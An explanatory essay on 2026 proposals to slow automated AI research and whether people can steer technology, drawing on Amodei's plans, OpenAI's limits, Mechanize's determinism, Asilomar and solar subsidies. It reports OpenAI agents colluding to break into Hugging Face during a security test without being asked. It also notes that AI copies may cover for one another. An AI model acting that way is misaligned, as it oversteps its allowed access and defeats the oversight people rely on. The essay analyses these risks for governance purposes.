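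Crawford admits that none of this is automatic. People would have to question the AI's advice, check facts themselves, demand audits and replace systems that perform badly. AI systems would need to check one another, and they should come from several developers, because copies of the same system may cover up for each other. As an example of failure, Crawford describes a student who lets ChatGPT write an essay and learns less.

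### Being unnecessary and being powerless

People can be useful without having power, and can keep power after they stop working, although the debate often treats losing usefulness and losing power as a single event. Enslaved workers on Caribbean sugar plantations did nearly all the work and had almost no power. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. That may not hold in an economy where nobody works, because pensioners now live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had its whole population retire.

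Restrepo's model shows how people could become unnecessary to the economy, but it has no government, so it can't show that they would lose power. Restrepo lists "decision-making" as a bottleneck, which can mean either the work of comparing options or the right to choose between them. For example, machines could do all the work of comparing ten possible research programmes while people kept the right to pick one.

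Kulveit and colleagues would be right only if machines took over policing and administration as well as production, and people failed to change the rules on tax and ownership while they still had the power to do so. Crawford would be right only if AI systems followed instructions and reported honestly on what they had done. Ordinary people would also need either a share in the machines or a government that could tax the machines, and enough of them would still have to be able to tell good advice from bad.

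Timing could determine which of the two outcomes occurs. When the invented economy had 200 units of compute, workers could demand a permanent share of it by threatening to halve output. By the time there were 200,000 units, they would have to rely on whatever rights they had already won.

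## The 2026 proposals to slow automated AI research, and whether people can set the course

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing automated AI research. They acted while their employers still needed them, which is when workers have the most bargaining power. By December, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI and the British prime minister had also made proposals. All these proposals assume that people can still influence how AI develops. The company Mechanize had already argued that people can't, because competition decides which technologies are developed.

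### The July letter

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", the employees wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and the rules that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

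The open letter had 1,134 signers on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*) and 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). An early count found 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). Most employees did not sign, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did. Both companies endorsed the letter.

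Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording allowed people to sign even though they disagreed about how bad the risks are. But it also meant that the signers never said what would justify using the tools.

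### Why companies do not slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one of two companies.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
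| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company scores one point more by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had slowed down.

Inspections can change the result. Suppose the two companies agree to slow down, and either one loses 4 points if inspectors catch it breaking the agreement. Racing then leaves a company worse off than complying if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violations. If the penalty is 2 points, they have to catch more than half. A proposal to slow AI therefore needs a reliable way to detect violations.

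### Amodei's September call and November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to take a security test separately had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

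Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

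On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only before they sell it.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
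3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency would hold back models that reach a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because a company can get past one by making its model safer. Parekh says the second and fifth parts together come close to a "license to train", since an agency could stop a model that posed no immediate danger.

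Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this and with Amodei's view that American states should stay free to pass stricter rules.

### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei himself proposed 60 to 90 days, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

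The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one generation of models would otherwise follow another. The table shows how many generations a company could build in a year if the wait for each one had to end before work on the next began.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
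| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6 | 4 |

At roughly today's pace, a 14-day wait makes little difference. It would matter much more if AI shortened the whole cycle to a few weeks. A fixed wait also rules out growth to infinity because, as Ord pointed out, such growth requires the cycle to shrink towards zero.

The wait would slow research less than the table implies, since a company could keep working with its older models in the meantime. It could also improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them advanced the frontier. And it would have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, which is hard when better debugging helps with both.

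In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days in total, while waiting 90 days for each would add about a year and a half.

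### OpenAI's limits and the Manchester Compact

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should increase people's power over their lives, and that this is a reason both to build it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They want the limits to rise only as companies show that their safeguards work. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But someone has to decide when to raise the limits, and according to Parekh the proposal specifies no government role or enforcement.

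Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also spoke that day, calling on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. G20 agreements are not legally binding, so the compact would need national laws or a treaty to give it legal force.

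| Proposal | Decisions that would stay with people | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Whether to slow down, once the tools exist | The tools for checking are what the signers want built |
| Amodei, September | The pace of progress and the safety standards | Evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei, November | Whether to train or release a model, and when it may help build the next | Risk assessments, licensed testers and evaluators inside each company |
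| OpenAI, November | How capable AI may become relative to people | Companies would show that safeguards work, but to whom is open |
| Manchester Compact | Final control over AI, with details to negotiate | Disclosure and independent checks |

Under any of these proposals, AI agents could continue to do the daily work of research, writing the code and running the experiments, while people decided whether to build the next model. But the person approving a training run would still depend on evidence that came mostly from AI systems.

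Evaluators inside a company can examine that evidence, but the public may not see it. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest further checks, including oversight of the data centres that run automated research and a way to pause particular jobs there. A government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. Because of this risk, Amodei asks for a defined legal procedure.

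### The opposition

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape rules for their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The motive is obvious, because slowing everyone down would help whoever is ahead. Karpf, who favours regulation, also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his September call, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

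The charge is strongest against rules that burden small companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objects to a threshold of 10^25 calculations in training, about a hundredth of what leading models use. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that threshold, so the rule would cover models that are now far behind the leading ones. A threshold based on what models can do would apply mainly to Anthropic and its closest rivals. It seems unlikely to shut out small competitors, unless testing became so expensive that they could never catch up.

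Sacks also argues that any company worried about the pace can slow down today without asking permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that he is partly right. But a company that slows down alone gives up its lead and still faces whatever its rivals build, so its reluctance doesn't prove that it is insincere.

AI companies that slow down together take a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less. Speeches in favour of a law are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed promise to delay products would be. The suit strengthens the case for legislation, since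 a law could slow all the companies without any agreement between them.

President Trump has gone back and forth on regulating AI. The Associated Press reported in September that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave America far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

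Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz accepts that competition for staff spreads good practices, but thinks even the best of them are inadequate. If he is right, a company that improves safety standards but also brings superintelligence sooner could easily do more harm than good.

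In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligent system, which nobody has measured.

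### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No federal law yet contains Amodei's five principles. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Parekh is more hopeful, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and senators are preparing a comprehensive bill. The bill would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

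The voluntary steps have gone further. The heads of the AI companies have signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, supports evaluators inside companies. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But Anthropic could reverse its decisions at any time.

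### Mechanize's argument that the course is already fixed

Mechanize is a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, it argues that people have little choice about technology. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, quotes the essay at length. The argument runs:

1. An invention follows soon after its prerequisites appear. Enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.
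2. Separate groups find the same solutions, because few solutions work.
3. So if one inventor holds back, another will soon make the same thing.
4. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes. They can't give up one that brings an overwhelming economic or military advantage.
5. AI that replaces workers will bring such an advantage, and tools that only assist them will not compete.
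6. Full automation will therefore come, and people can only choose whether to hurry it or wait for others.

For the second step, Mechanize compares the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519. Their societies had developed apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Similarly, vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

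In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones, probably just as soon.

For the fourth step, Mechanize contrasts nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and rivers also produce electricity. But nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them.

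### Where the argument goes too far

Drago compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He thinks the view also gives companies an excuse, because nobody can blame them for building a technology if it was bound to come.

Many of Drago's counterexamples are inventions that people did not make or did not use. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, although people could have pushed the carts. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer, and nobody made anything as complex again for well over a thousand years. A defender of Mechanize can answer that useful inventions get made and used eventually. Drago replies that without a time limit, no evidence could count against the theory.

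The comparison with the Aztecs also has a problem with timing. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, more than two thousand years before the earliest known writing in Mexico. That both regions developed writing is decent evidence that some inventions are likely wherever conditions suit them, but it doesn't show that a ten-year delay is impossible.

The simultaneous inventions support a narrower conclusion than Mechanize draws. They show that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, because others are close behind. A rule that stopped all of them at once could make a difference. If the patent office and every government had agreed to forbid telephones, the ban would have stopped Gray as well as Bell. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's also include only things that were invented, so they can't show how often an invention fails to appear when the conditions for it are in place.

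Drago sees leverage in the small number of people who can advance AI, and mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because companies that automate their research depend less on any one researcher's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on people for their most important ideas and decisions, so the signers of the July letter have some power for now.

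### Dafoe on competition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, offers a better account of when technology leaves people little choice. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for a year sees people making choices, while someone who studies the world over centuries sees societies adopting similar tools.

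Dafoe attributes the larger pattern to economic and military competition. A country can reject a useful technology, but rivals that adopt it may grow richer, conquer the country or frighten it into following. Nobody has to intend this result. Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted guns after unifying the country around 1600 and did little to improve them for two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese saw how far behind they were and soon built a modern army and navy.

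On this account, people have more choice when competition is weaker. Mechanize treats competition as fixed, but a treaty or law that binds all competitors reduces it, much as the inspectors did in the two-company game. Japan's restrictions lasted only until outsiders could challenge them. An American law on AI has the same weakness if Chinese companies can catch up.

Even Mechanize's best example, nuclear weapons, fits Dafoe's account at least as well as Mechanize's own. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Alliances, inspections and threats persuaded many countries that could have built a bomb not to. Governments didn't prevent the technology, but they greatly influenced who got it.

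### Recombinant DNA, which scientists delayed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. That bacterium lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if it escaped, so Berg put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment. About seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976, and researchers who broke them could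 lose their funding. Officials relaxed the rules as the experiments continued without an accident. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

Asilomar closely resembles the AI proposals in some ways. The people doing the research asked for the delay, before anyone had been hurt, and Asilomar's rising levels of precaution are like Amodei's thresholds. But fairly few laboratories could do the experiments at the time of Asilomar, most of them relied on public money, and none yet had a product to sell, so a delay of a few months did them little harm. Anthropic, by contrast, answers to shareholders and has competitors that could overtake it within months.

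The Soviet Union is the more worrying comparison. In 1972 it signed a binding treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge programme to develop them, which included genetic engineering. The treaty had no inspections. The scientists' delay worked for research done in the open, where a researcher's reputation and grants depended on compliance, but the Soviet military programme was secret.

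### Solar power, which governments brought forward

Drago's best example of people steering technology is renewable energy. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and for years almost no one but satellite builders could afford them. In the mid-1970s panels cost more than $100 per watt after adjusting for inflation. Governments paid for research, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. Manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, built larger factories to meet the demand. Panels now cost well under a dollar per watt.

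Subsidies worked because solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. The price fell by roughly a fifth every time the total number ever made doubled. At that rate, a fall from $100 to 50 cents takes about 24 doublings, since 0.8 to the 24th power is about 1/200. Private buyers would not have paid for the early doublings, so governments did. Once panels were cheap, companies bought them to save money, and competition began to favour the cleaner technology.

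This shows that people can change the order in which technologies become useful, but it didn't stop the use of the older technology. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Renewables produce about a third of the world's electricity. Drago writes that they supply close to half, but that is nearer their share of generating capacity.

Early spending can make a neglected approach competitive in AI, as it can in energy, and Drago hopes this will work for AI that assists people. But customers can't tell solar electricity from coal electricity, while employers would notice that only an AI that replaces a worker saves a whole salary. Subsidies would have to make up that difference for as long as it lasted. The switch to solar also took half a century, and AI companies hope to automate their research within a few years. Safety tools look like a better candidate for early spending, since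 a company can use them together with its most capable models.

### Whether, when, in what order and for what purpose

People may control one of these and not the others, and the evidence differs a good deal between them.

People will probably find it hardest to control whether automated AI research arrives at all. It is already partly here, several companies are working on it, and its economic and military value is enormous. Societies have held back from some things they could do, but those like human cloning offered less to gain. Scientists have cloned sheep since 1996 and nobody is known to have cloned a person, but a cloned person would give a company or an army no advantage. Preventing full automation for good would require an agreement among all the leading countries, with inspections that work, and no closely similar agreement has succeeded before.

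People can more easily change **when** it arrives, at least by a little. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that American officials' concerns delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These measures postponed releases, not research, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's own delays in training are better evidence that the timing can change, though they lasted weeks or months. If METR's trend continues, AI's time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and 77% in 90, so even short delays affect which model exists when something goes wrong. A delay of several years looks unlikely without China's cooperation.

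Controlling the order of inventions has the best historical support, because it does not require anyone to give up a valuable technology permanently. Governments made solar power cheap decades before the market would have, and biologists developed weakened bacteria before they resumed the riskiest experiments. Chan and colleagues show why order matters for AI, which could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient, so if models that can design viruses come first, the vaccines may be too late. Amodei's thresholds would hold back a dangerous ability until its safeguard was ready. They would work less well where the same ability is both the danger and the safeguard, such as finding security holes, which can help people repair or exploit them.

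People also have considerable control over the **purpose** of research, mostly through money. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes, tax incentives, grants of computing power and advance market commitments, in which governments promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries, and manufacturers expanded production to supply them. A government could make the same offer for an AI-designed treatment for a neglected disease. But the money comes from governments, companies and wealthy donors, so most people would influence research purposes only through their votes and what they buy.

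Paying for research towards a chosen goal also works only if the AI pursues that goal. When OpenAI gave its agents a security test in July, they attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. A government that offers a prize for a new drug can refuse to pay for one that fails its trials, but it has no such remedy against an AI system that pursues another goal while doing the research.
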